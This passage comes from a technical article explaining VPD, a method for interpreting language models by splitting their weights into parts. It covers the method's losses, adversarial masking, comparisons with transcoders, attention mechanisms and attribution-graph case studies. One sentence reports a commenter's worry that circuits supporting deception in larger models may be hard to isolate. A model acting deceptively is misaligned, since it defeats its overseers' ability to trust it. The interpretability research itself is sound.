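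With only the active subcomponents in place, the final prediction barely changed, but the first layer's attention pattern differed noticeably from the original. This may not be a fault, because the losses covered only the final prediction. Most of the first layer's attention has no effect on that prediction, so it isn't needed under this definition of "active".

They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active across both. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit had removed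 the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

The figure of 96 subcomponents makes the model look sparser than it is, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends evenly to every position, with all its scores at 0. Accounts also differ on what the experiment covered. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as a decomposition of a single layer, while Christensen and Smith describe masking subsets of several decomposed layers and compare the 96 subcomponents with the whole model.

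Using so little text causes a more serious problem. The activations on two sentences cover only a few directions, and Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that nothing determines what a subcomponent does in the other directions. They decomposed a 12-layer model on two short Python prompts. The subcomponents reproduced the model's output on both prompts, but removing any of them had large side effects on other text. Christensen and Smith's test on unrelated facts was less demanding because it used about 100 short sentences instead of general text.

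### Five losses

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition, which they abbreviated as VPD because they had already used APD for an earlier method. They applied it to a four-layer transformer they had trained on The Pile, a large collection of text and code. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings, which turn tokens into activations and back. Each layer has six weight matrices. The attention part has query, key, value and output matrices, and the MLP part has one matrix leading into its neurons and one leading out. VPD decomposed all 24 matrices but not the embeddings.

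VPD keeps SPD's basic scheme. Its training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under damaging masks | 0.5 |
| random reconstruction | the same under random masks | 0.5 |
| importance | $\sum_c g_c^p$, averaged over token positions | 0.0002 |
| frequency | $\sum_c g_c^p \log_2(1 + n_c)$, averaged over token positions | 0.0001 |
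| remainder | mean squared entry of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

Here $n_c$, the sum of $g_c^p$ over all positions in the batch, roughly counts how often subcomponent $c$ is active. The power $p$ starts at 2, which makes training easier, and falls steadily to 0.4. An importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the importance loss at $p = 2$ but 0.16 at $p = 0.4$, so the loss becomes more like a count of active subcomponents as $p$ falls.

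The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out of a matrix:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

With $\Delta$ included, the pieces always sum exactly to the original weights. Its importance is 0 by definition, so any mask may remove all or part of it. Without this rule, VPD could leave complicated computations in $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ can have a high rank. The last loss also keeps $\Delta$ small. That loss accounts for about 24 of the final total of 24.6, but only because its coefficient is so large. Removing $\Delta$ from every matrix hardly changes the model's predictions.

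The frequency loss is meant to separate unrelated computations that share a subcomponent. Suppose one subcomponent serves two computations, each needed at four positions in a batch. If it stays whole, it is active eight times. If VPD splits it, each half is active four times, so the importance loss is the same, but the sum behind the frequency loss falls from $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ to $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$. Bushnaq and colleagues also give a description-length argument for the logarithm. They argue that a subcomponent used more often must be stored more precisely because its rounding errors affect more outputs. They say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

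### The new importance network

SPD gives each subcomponent its own small network, which usually takes only that subcomponent's reading as input. VPD replaces these with a single transformer for the whole model. At each token position, the transformer receives the activations that enter each of the 24 matrices in the original forward pass. VPD first rescales each of these 24 vectors to a standard size and joins them into one list of 27,648 numbers, so the transformer receives the directions of the activations but not their original lengths. It attends to both earlier and later tokens, so an importance at one position can depend on later tokens, which the language model can't use at that point.

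This solves the problem of the two-piece neuron, where the suppressing piece $P_2$ has the same reading on inputs (1, 3) and (0, 3) but is needed only on the first. A network that sees the whole input can give $P_2$ a different importance in each case. However, finding out which subcomponents are active on a new text requires running this importance network. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model.

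### How the attack works

VPD sets the multipliers with SPD's formula, $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$, and calls the numbers $r_c$ sources. It draws them at random for one reconstruction loss, as SPD does, and uses gradient ascent for the other:

1. Run the model with the current masks and measure the divergence from its original output.
2. Compute the gradient of this divergence with respect to every source.
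3. Move the sources in the direction that increases the divergence, and clip them to between 0 and 1.
4. After two such updates, run the model again and use the result to train the subcomponents and the importance network, updating the sources a third time.
5. Start the next batch with the sources from the last one.

Both reconstruction losses mask a randomly chosen subset of the 24 matrices and leave the rest intact. This replaces SPD's separate pass for each matrix, which would take too much compute in a larger model.

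The attack makes the importance value learned for the two-piece neuron more accurate. On input (1, 3), the neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(2m_1 - 3m_2)$, which is 0 when both pieces are whole. If $P_1$ is removable and $P_2$ has importance $g$, the worst mask keeps $P_1$ whole and shrinks $P_2$ to $g$, so the output is $2 - 3g$. With squared error and an importance penalty of 0.003, training against this mask puts $g$ at 0.6665, just below the correct value of ⅔. Training with random masks gave about 0.60, because they rarely came near the worst case.

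Gradient ascent can miss a harmful mask, depending on where it starts. If both multipliers start at 1, the neuron is off, the gradient is zero, and the sources don't move. If they start at 0.9 and 0.2, the neuron is on, and the attack soon reaches the worst mask. Failing to find a harmful mask therefore doesn't prove that none exists, which is one reason to keep the random masks as well.

During training, every position in every text slot of the batch has its own set of sources. The texts change at each step while the sources carry over, so the attack builds up over many batches without much extra compute. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut could leave the sources stuck at a poor local maximum, which would make the adversarial loss useless. To evaluate the result, they start a new attack on each batch, take more steps, and make all the texts in the batch share the same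 sources.

### What the active subcomponents reproduce

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were active at each token position. Most of the live subcomponents are in the first layer (3,709) and the last layer (3,472), while the second layer has only 848.

These numbers imply that VPD treats many of the weights as unused. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432. If the original matrices have full rank, as trained matrices usually do, then 9,972 rank-one pieces can't add up to them. The rest must be in the remainder and in subcomponents that are almost never important, all of which should be removable on nearly any text.

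Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the model predicts new text under different masks. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. The last column shows how far through its original training the model was when it reached the same cross-entropy. All rows except the first leave out the remainder.

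| Weights in use | Cross-entropy | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| only importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| importances as multipliers | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| only importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

If the inactive subcomponents had no effect, every mask that keeps the active ones whole would give a cross-entropy of about 2.72. Removing all the inactive ones raises it to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a fifth. Each inactive subcomponent has a small effect, but their combined effect is clear. The rows for importances above 0 and above 0.1 are nearly equal, so subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 contribute little.

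The loss looks larger in the last column because language models improve quickly at first and then slowly, so a rise of only 0.01 corresponds to losing 18% of the training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one comparable result, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% of GPT-4's training compute when it replaced the activations at a single layer. VPD recovers about as much while decomposing every layer, but the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison means little.

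VPD could have scored much better in the fourth row if it had been trained on the mask that uses the importances themselves as multipliers. Christensen and Smith included a loss for this mask. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training on such masks gives almost perfect reconstruction, but they left the loss out because a decomposition can learn to reproduce the output under one fixed mask without matching how the original model works. 2.94 is therefore a fairer measure than the lower number such training would have produced.

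### Are the inactive subcomponents really inactive?

The results under attack are much less favourable than these averages. The next table shows the KL divergence from the original output after different numbers of attack steps, on a batch of 128 texts. The adversary can remove only inactive subcomponents, the unprotected fraction of partly important ones, and the remainder.

| Attack steps | Divergence |
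|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Under random masks, the divergence is about 0.24. After 20 steps it is more than three times as large, though the generated text is still not complete nonsense. After 160 steps the divergence is 25.3 and the output is useless. This is far worse than guessing, since a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$.

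The decomposition thus fails the strict definition of "active", under which any combination of removals must leave the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because an attack can exploit otherwise harmless interference. They want to rule out systematic flaws, which would affect many inputs, but not masks that exploit the noise on a single input. Suppose someone erases a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. If the decomposition has systematic flaws, this edit could damage the model on many other subjects. But the edit is very unlikely to match the exact pattern of noise on some unrelated text, and even if it did, only the model's output on that text would get worse.

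They accept that the inactive subcomponents then contribute slightly to the output. An explanation that omits these subcomponents is much shorter but only mostly faithful, and they think this trade is usually worthwhile.

I find this argument persuasive in general, but it doesn't account well for the collapse in the table.

The evaluation uses the same sources for all 128 texts so that the attack can't adapt to any one of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 subcomponents with 0.001 of interference each, the worst mask for a single text produced a total of 5. If the signs of the interference are unrelated from text to text, a mask shared by 128 texts can raise the average total to only about 0.35. This kind of noise would therefore largely cancel out, and a divergence of 25 across the whole batch suggests that the same flaws affect many texts.

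Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect that much higher robustness is possible. They suggest, for example, aiming the attack at combinations of subcomponents that are more likely to do harm, such as those active on other texts in the same batch.

The adversarial training clearly helped, though. Without it, the same attack could make the model worse than random. It helped most when the sources were small and nearly all the inactive subcomponents were therefore removed, a case that random masks almost never test. For this model, an importance of 0 is decent evidence that removing a subcomponent, or many chosen without regard to the damage, does limited harm, but it doesn't guarantee this for every combination.

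### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder, whose units are called latents. A per-layer transcoder reproduces one MLP layer, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. The researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose for a given number of active units.

Those units are hard to count fairly because a cross-layer latent affects several layers and VPD uses two matrices per MLP layer. They were therefore counted in three ways: per module, per reconstructed MLP layer, and by the total number of active parameters. VPD had the better trade-off each time. But the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output, whereas VPD was trained to reproduce the final output, which is closer to what the test measures.

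VPD no longer outperformed the transcoders once they were also trained on the final output. The results then depended on whether the transcoders received the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders tested on the kind of input they were trained on and on the other kind.

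| Method | Same input as in training | Other input |
|---|---|---|
| transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| transcoders trained on altered activations | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's training has no such division, so its row gives the range over all the tests. The transcoders match or beat VPD under familiar conditions and fail badly under the others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each MLP layer does, and the size of the failures supports this. Someone who only wants a sparse replacement for the MLP layers could still prefer the transcoders, but VPD's stability matters more for deciding which parts of the original model are active.

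To compare interpretability, a language model had to find the one text in a set that did not activate a given unit. VPD did much better when subcomponents counted as active only above an importance of 0.1. With this threshold, it was competitive with transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained on the final output. The threshold is reasonable, since leaving out the subcomponents below it raised the cross-entropy by only 0.01, but VPD's result depends on it.

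### Feature splitting and reproducibility

When a transcoder gets more latents, it tends to replace a general latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In the extreme, it could use a separate latent for every training example. VPD should resist this because a mask that switched on all the narrow pieces would make the signal too strong, which is also why the hidden identity matrix did not split into five pieces.

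Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and accuracy and sparsity hardly changed. (The count of 9,972 uses the other definition of "alive".) In the transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is strong evidence that VPD does not split features merely because more subcomponents are available.

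A second test compared small and large decompositions directly. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57% of the latents had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest. This is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's subcomponents vary a good deal between runs.

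That variation is visible when only the random seed changes. Writing vectors from one run had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with their closest matches in another, and reading vectors averaged 0.52. Untrained vectors score about 0.13. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 with their usual training, but only 0.44 when trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have one correct decomposition, and there may be many that are equally faithful. If so, saying that a particular subcomponent is active on an input is true only relative to one run of the method.

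### Larger models

Larger models may not be sparse enough for this approach. The commenter who questioned VPD's reliance on rarely used components worried that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those that might support deception, are probably useful on many tokens, especially after post-training. The developers thought that separating two frequently used circuits should lower the training loss unless they are always used together, but did not know whether the optimization would separate them in practice.

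A small calculation shows why it might not. Suppose a matrix contains two circuits of rank one, each needed on a share $q$ of tokens, independently of the other. With the correct split, an average of $2q$ subcomponents are active per token. If each subcomponent mixes the two circuits, both are needed whenever either circuit is, so the average is $2(2q - q^2)$. The correct split lowers the count from 0.38 to 0.2 at $q = 0.1$, but only from 1.9998 to 1.98 at $q = 0.99$. With a reduction of only 1%, training could easily fail to find the correct split.

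The main outside evidence on larger models is the odd-one-out test by Cao and colleagues, in which random guessing would score 20%. The table adds two more models and a higher threshold to the earlier Gemma result.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD, importance above 0 | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 53% | 22% | 26% |
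| VPD with a local loss, above 0.1 | 41% | 38% | 34% |

The threshold that helped a lot in the four-layer model also helps in GPT-2 small, but it barely helps in the two larger models. The settings may explain part of the failure. Cao and colleagues trained VPD on 2 billion tokens, while the original run used about 13 billion. Their weight on the importance loss was 20 times smaller, and their weight on the remainder was 10,000 times smaller. They used 24,576 subcomponents for the GPT-2 matrix, while Bushnaq and colleagues used 3,072 for a matrix of the same shape.

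Cao and colleagues also kept VPD's loss weights the same for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say the importance weight and learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model. The weights for a single matrix may differ from those for 24, so these differences aren't necessarily mistakes. Cao and colleagues tried adjusting the importance weight automatically during training, but this did not help. Their results show at least that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, though a properly tuned run might do better.

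They then decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, but they used their own method, which doesn't require inactive components to be removable in any combination. The result therefore doesn't answer the question for VPD.

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the compute by decomposing only what a chosen kind of text needs. Their method trains on the chosen text and general text together. On the chosen text, an attack can remove the remainder, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On general text, the remainder stays whole and absorbs every mechanism that the chosen text doesn't use. Training on general text also prevents the subcomponents from having arbitrary effects on other text, which was the weakness of decomposing GPT-2 small on two sentences.

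They applied this to the same four-layer model, with CSS code as the chosen text. Using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition, they found 1,638 subcomponents, about 90 of them active at a time. The divergence under attack was 0.45, which is better than the full decomposition's result, but CSS is much more uniform than The Pile, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A model built from these subcomponents alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but broke down on other languages, where it was 2 or more.

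To check whether decompositions of overlapping tasks agree, they also decomposed the four-layer model on two Python prompts together and then on each separately. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions. This is encouraging, given how much full decompositions vary between seeds, though two memorised phrases are an easy case.

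Their largest model has 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, three times as many as the model that VPD decomposed. In it, they recovered 248 subcomponents for the same two prompts. At the time, the four-layer model was still the largest that anyone had decomposed on its full range of text.

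## Active components in attention and on single prompts

VPD lists which of the four-layer model's subcomponents are active at each token, but not what they do together. Bushnaq and colleagues used this list to study one attention layer in detail and to trace the computation behind a few predictions. They also changed the model's behaviour by rewriting one subcomponent.

### Large activations that don't matter

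Their analysis uses subcomponent activation and causal importance side by side, and the two often disagree.

For example, the query subcomponent 1.attn.q:308 has a large activation on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs, such as "seems" and "remain". (The name gives the layer, counted from 0, then the matrix and the subcomponent's number, so this one is in the second layer.) But it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a risk". After "he", "she" or "they", its activation is still large, but one can usually remove it without harm.

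A query can affect the output only by changing where a head attends, which requires a matching key at an earlier token. This query interacts most strongly with two key subcomponents: 1.attn.k:218, which responds to "it", and 1.attn.k:485, which responds most to "there" and also to "here" and "it". When neither has responded to an earlier token, the query has little to match, and removing it hardly changes the attention pattern. Similarly, removing the piece $P_1$ of the two-piece neuron made little difference when $P_2$ kept the neuron off.

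The mechanism is cruder than the grammatical rule it resembles. For example, a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" several clauses earlier.

### The attention score as a sum over pairs

The matching of queries and keys follows from the formula for the attention score. Take one head $h$, a current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$, a distance $\tau = t - s$ apart. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score is

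$$z^h_{t,s} = (W_Q^h x_t)^\top R_\tau\, (W_K^h x_s)$$

where $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance. It is how this model takes word order into account. Now replace each matrix by its sum of subcomponents and multiply out:

$$z^h_{t,s} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_s)\,\bigl(u_c^h\bigr)^\top R_\tau\, u_{c'}^h$$

Here $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. The small remainders of the two matrices add a few more terms. Each pair contributes the product of the query's reading of the current token, the key's reading of the earlier token, and a number that depends only on the weights and the distance between the two tokens. If either reading is zero, the pair contributes nothing. In layer 1, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are alive, which makes 720 pairs.

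The formula also shows how one subcomponent can act in several heads. The layer has six heads, and each writing vector $u_c$ has 768 entries, 128 for each head. The vector $u_c^h$ is the part of $u_c$ for head $h$, while all six heads share the reading vector $v_c$. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most query and key subcomponents have sizeable weights in several heads.

Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and scaling the results to add up to one. Each score is a sum over pairs, so a pair that contributes 3 to a score multiplies the weight by $e^3 \approx 20$ before scaling. A pair that contributes the same amount at every position doesn't change the weights, however large the amount, because the scaling cancels it.

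The effect of a pair on the attention weights also depends on the other pairs, because the pairs' contributions add up exactly in the scores but not in the weights. Suppose there are two positions, and one pair adds 3 to the score of the first. If no other pair contributes, removing this pair lowers the first position's weight from 0.953 to 0.5. If other pairs already add 5 to the first score, removing it lowers the weight only from 0.9997 to 0.993.

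### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model it is head 1 of layer 1, which places about 60% of its attention there. Several other heads in the layer also attend more to recent tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair, the query subcomponent 1.attn.q:316 and the key subcomponent 1.attn.k:329. These have the largest weights in their matrices and are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Since both are needed on almost every token, the pair's contribution depends mainly on distance, through the rotation, and little on which words are present.

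$R_\tau$ rotates different coordinates at different rates, so the third factor in the formula is a sum of waves in $\tau$. The waves can reinforce each other at short distances and cancel at longer ones. For example, $\cos(\tau - 1) + \cos\bigl(\tfrac{\tau-1}{2}\bigr)$ equals 2 at a distance of 1 and −0.92 at a distance of 4. The pair's measured interaction has this general form in head 1 and several others, where it is strongly positive for recent tokens and weak or negative for distant ones.

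To test the pair's role, they removed query subcomponents one at a time and averaged the attention patterns over many prompts. Removing 1.attn.q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly favoured them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. But removing 1.attn.q:316 deletes all 48 pairs that contain it. A narrower test subtracted only this pair's term from the attention scores and recomputed the attention weights, which eliminated the attention to recent tokens. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that this pair produces the behaviour across heads.

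The narrower check matters because 1.attn.q:316 has a second role. It also interacts with 1.attn.k:119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the", and is causally important on 16% of tokens. This interaction is strongest at longer distances and directs attention to the last boundary between phrases or lines. Since both roles use the same query subcomponent, knowing that it is active is not very informative about what the layer is doing unless one also knows which key subcomponents are active.

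Bushnaq and colleagues then asked whether the heads fetch the same information from the previous token. They compared the directions the heads read from and write to, and found about as much overlap as random matrices would have. This weakly suggests that the heads carry different information, which would let the layer bring forward more than the 128 numbers one head can hold.

In their forum discussion of the paper, they also used the previous-token pair as their example of a mechanism that VPD can find even though it is active on almost every token.

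Cao and colleagues ran a similar test in GPT-2 small, using components found by their own method. In the task with two names, one head attends to the repeated name, which helps later heads avoid copying it. Deleting one query component and one key component from the weights greatly reduced this attention, so the analysis by pairs isn't limited to VPD or to a four-layer model.

### Gradients between active subcomponents

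A prediction depends on many layers in sequence, and pairs within one attention layer cover only one step. To follow the rest, Bushnaq and colleagues measure how strongly each active subcomponent influences later ones, and for this they return to gradients. The influence of an earlier subcomponent $c'$ on a later one $c$ is

$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

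where $a_{c'}$ and $a_c$ are the two readings, $v \cdot x$, and $g_{c'}$ is the causal importance of the earlier subcomponent. The asterisk means that they block the backward pass at every other subcomponent, so that the gradient measures only direct influence.

Blocking indirect paths keeps their influence from being counted twice. Suppose the readings are $a = 2$, $b = 3a = 6$ and $c = a + b = 8$. The ordinary gradient of $c$ with respect to $a$ is 4, because $a$ acts both directly and through $b$, so the influence of $a$ would be $4 \times 2 = 8$. Adding the influence of $b$, which is 6, gives 14, but $c$ is only 8. With the path through $b$ blocked, the influence of $a$ is 2 and the total is 8. The graph still contains the indirect path, as a link from $a$ to $b$ followed by a link from $b$ to $c$.

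The result is an attribution graph, with subcomponents as nodes and influences as links. Most links join subcomponents at the same token, but links from keys and values to the attention output can also run from an earlier token to a later one, showing where information moves through the text. Positive and negative influences may cancel when added up over a whole dataset, so Bushnaq and colleagues also compute a version based on the absolute value of the later reading.

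Ablation has already selected the active subcomponents, so a misleading gradient can't remove a needed one from the graph. It can still make a link look too weak or too strong, and links that pass through a saturated softmax are likely to look too weak.

### Finding what one prediction needs

Even a short prompt activates hundreds of subcomponents, because the importance network looks for everything the model needs to reproduce its whole output at every position. Someone who wants to explain a single word needs a shorter list. Bushnaq and colleagues find one by optimizing the importances again for that word:

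1. Run the importance network on the prompt and keep the subcomponents with an importance above 0 at each position. The importance of all others stays at 0.
2. Give each remaining subcomponent an adjustable importance, which starts at the value from the network.
3. Choose a target, such as a high probability for "her" after "lost".
4. Lower the importances as far as possible while the target survives random and adversarial masks. The model and the subcomponents stay fixed.

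The adversary can choose masks only for subcomponents that were active on the prompt, and the rest receive random masks. This limit keeps the adversary from exploiting noise, which is a risk because the mask for a single prompt can't be shared with other texts.

Using a single word as the target changes what "active" means, because the output no longer has to stay the same. The loss is the negative logarithm of the target word's probability, so it keeps falling as that probability rises above its original value. A subcomponent that normally lowers the word's probability is therefore not needed to keep the loss low, although it does affect the original prediction. The method also allows a loss that preserves the whole output distribution at one position, but the two case studies below use the single-word target.

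### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The graph for this prediction contains 150 subcomponents, and two paths have the largest positive influence on the output.

The first path carries information about gender from "princess" through two subcomponents of the first MLP layer. The second of these responds to female names and text about women, but also to some unrelated scientific text. The last attention layer then moves the information to "lost". The key involved is active on almost every token, which suggests that this layer is attending to the previous token in general, not searching for gender. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this path's attention output subcomponent from the original model, the top prediction changed to "his".

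The second path starts at "lost" and runs through the MLP in layer 2, where one subcomponent responds to verbs and the next raises the probability of a pronoun. The verb subcomponent's response depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it has an importance of 1 on the first "like" and 0 on the second.

They also optimized a graph without random or adversarial masks, using the importances as the only mask. This graph kept just six subcomponents, nearly all from the two paths above. The table compares the probability of the correct pronoun under different masks, and includes a third graph for "The prince lost his crown".

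| Graph | Subcomponents | Original model | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "her", small | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his" | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

By the loose definition of "active", the six subcomponents explain the prediction very well, because they alone give the right word a higher probability than the original model does. They also predict "her" on "The lady lost her crown", although random masks lower its probability there to 0.275. But if an adversary may restore some of the other subcomponents wholly or partly, the prediction fails, because the six can't suppress the paths that favour other words. Optimizing with random masks alone doesn't prevent this. A graph optimized that way kept 14 subcomponents, and its probability for "her" also fell below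 0.0005 under attack.

In the same forum discussion, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that these failures cast doubt on most subnetworks in the literature, because researchers usually find them without an adversary. The concern is well founded, although the evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model. Their own larger graphs aren't fully robust. Adversarial masks lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443, and the optimization used only four attack steps. A longer attack might break the larger graphs too, as it did the full decomposition.

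The graphs for "princess" and "prince" share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, including the path from the verb. The "prince" graph lacks the path that carries femaleness. In its place, the small version of the graph has four subcomponents that respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Running these four and the small graph's other two subcomponents on the "princess" prompt produces "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model produces "his" by default and requires a signal to produce "her".

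That last test is weak evidence, because the optimization picked those six subcomponents for their ability to produce "his". Removing the female signal from the original model is better evidence, because the prediction switched to "his" even though nearly all the weights stayed in place.

### Closing an angle bracket

In the second case, the prompt is `< u , v >`, and the model predicts the closing bracket after `v` with probability 0.547. This requires information from three tokens earlier. The graph has 158 subcomponents, many of which specialise in closing brackets and similar marks.

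One MLP subcomponent in layer 3 and one in layer 2 have the largest influence on the output. Removing the layer 3 subcomponent from the original model lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the layer 2 subcomponent lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. With both removed, the model still predicts a closing mark but favours the wrong kind, such as a round bracket.

The two subcomponents don't appear to be redundant. Removing them individually lowers the log-odds by 1.86 and 1.32. If these effects add, removing both should leave a probability of 0.048, close to the measured 0.046. If either were a backup for the other, removing both would lower the log-odds by much more than the sum of the individual effects.

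Attention carries information about the opening bracket to `v` in two stages that partly build on each other. In layer 1, the always-active query 1.attn.q:316 meets two familiar keys at the opening bracket, the one for recent tokens and the one for punctuation. What this layer writes at `v` helps to activate a more specific query in layer 2, which matches keys for opening brackets and quotation marks. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the graph's attention output subcomponents at `v` from the original model, one layer at a time:

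| Removed at `v` | Probability of the closing bracket |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.547 |
| layer 1 attention outputs | 0.015 |
| layer 2 attention outputs | 0.02 |
| layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 |

Without the layer 2 outputs, the probability of a round closing bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279, so layer 2 helps determine which kind of bracket to close. The exception in layer 3 is a subcomponent that strongly influences many later ones. Removing it ruins the prediction, probably because it sets the usual size of the activations and not because it carries information about brackets.

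The layer 1 outputs give the clearest evidence in either case study for using adversarial masks. Removing them from the original model nearly eliminates the prediction, and removing them from the graph lowers its probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks. But when the importances are the only mask, the probability stays at about 1.000 after the same removal, so these essential subcomponents would appear unnecessary. Optimizing for this bracket without an adversary gives a graph of only 14 subcomponents, which fails completely under adversarial masks.

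Bushnaq and colleagues also used the graph to predict that the model might close the bracket directly after `u`, since none of the queries seemed to depend on the comma before `v`. It does, with the closing bracket as its top choice at a probability of 0.119. It doesn't predict a closing bracket right after the comma. A correct prediction on an input not used to build the graph is better support than a plausible reading of the links.

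### Why the graph isn't the computation

An attribution graph does not fully explain how the model computes its output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody could calculate the output from the graph alone. A link shows how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a single input, but not the function that connects them.

The graph can show identical links for a sum and for a function that behaves like a logical "and". Suppose a later reading is either $a + b$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the gradients are 1 in both cases, so the graph shows two links of strength 1. If $b$ is removed, the first function gives 1, while the second gives 0 because it requires both inputs.

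This gap is small where two subcomponents have only a linear connection and layer normalisation between them, as is the case for most inputs to queries, keys, values and MLP neurons. The outputs of neurons and attention heads are harder to deal with. A reading taken after an MLP's neurons could in principle depend on every subcomponent that feeds them, and on interactions between those subcomponents that a list of their separate influences would miss.

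Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect simpler behaviour. A circuit that recalls where the Eiffel Tower is and one that does arithmetic with months would interfere with each other if they used the same neurons at the same time, so training should keep unrelated circuits apart. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that a decomposition in which many subcomponents can be removed freely must have few strong interactions.

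To test this, they built a rough measure of how strongly subcomponent $c'$ interferes with $c$ at the neurons. It multiplies the overlap in the neurons they write to by the overlap in the tokens on which they are important:

$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |u_{i,c}|\,|u_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i |u_{i,c}|^2} \times \frac{\sum_t |g_{t,c}\,a_{t,c}|\,|g_{t,c'}\,a_{t,c'}|}{\sum_t |g_{t,c}\,a_{t,c}|^2}$$

Here $i$ runs over neurons and $t$ over tokens. Every subcomponent scores 1 with itself. Suppose $c$ writes to two neurons with strengths 2 and 1 and is important on two tokens, while $c'$ writes only to the second neuron, with strength 1, and is important on one of those tokens. If all the readings are 1, then $I_{c,c'} = \tfrac15 \times \tfrac12 = 0.1$, but $I_{c',c} = 1$. The measure isn't symmetric because $c$ acts everywhere $c'$ does but mostly acts elsewhere.

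In the first MLP layer, most values are far below 1. Many of the large ones lie within groups of related subcomponents, and others come from a small number of subcomponents that interact with nearly everything. This pattern is encouraging because one could study each group separately and treat the few widely interacting subcomponents as special cases.

Bushnaq and colleagues stress, however, that the measure is crude. It doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output. Components that share a neuron also don't always interact nonlinearly, because GELU is almost a straight line well above zero, so their contributions there add. Layer 1's MLP has unusually many interactions, which they take as a possible sign that the decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological". The most detailed attention results, including the pair for the previous token, come from the same layer.

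### Rewriting a subcomponent by hand

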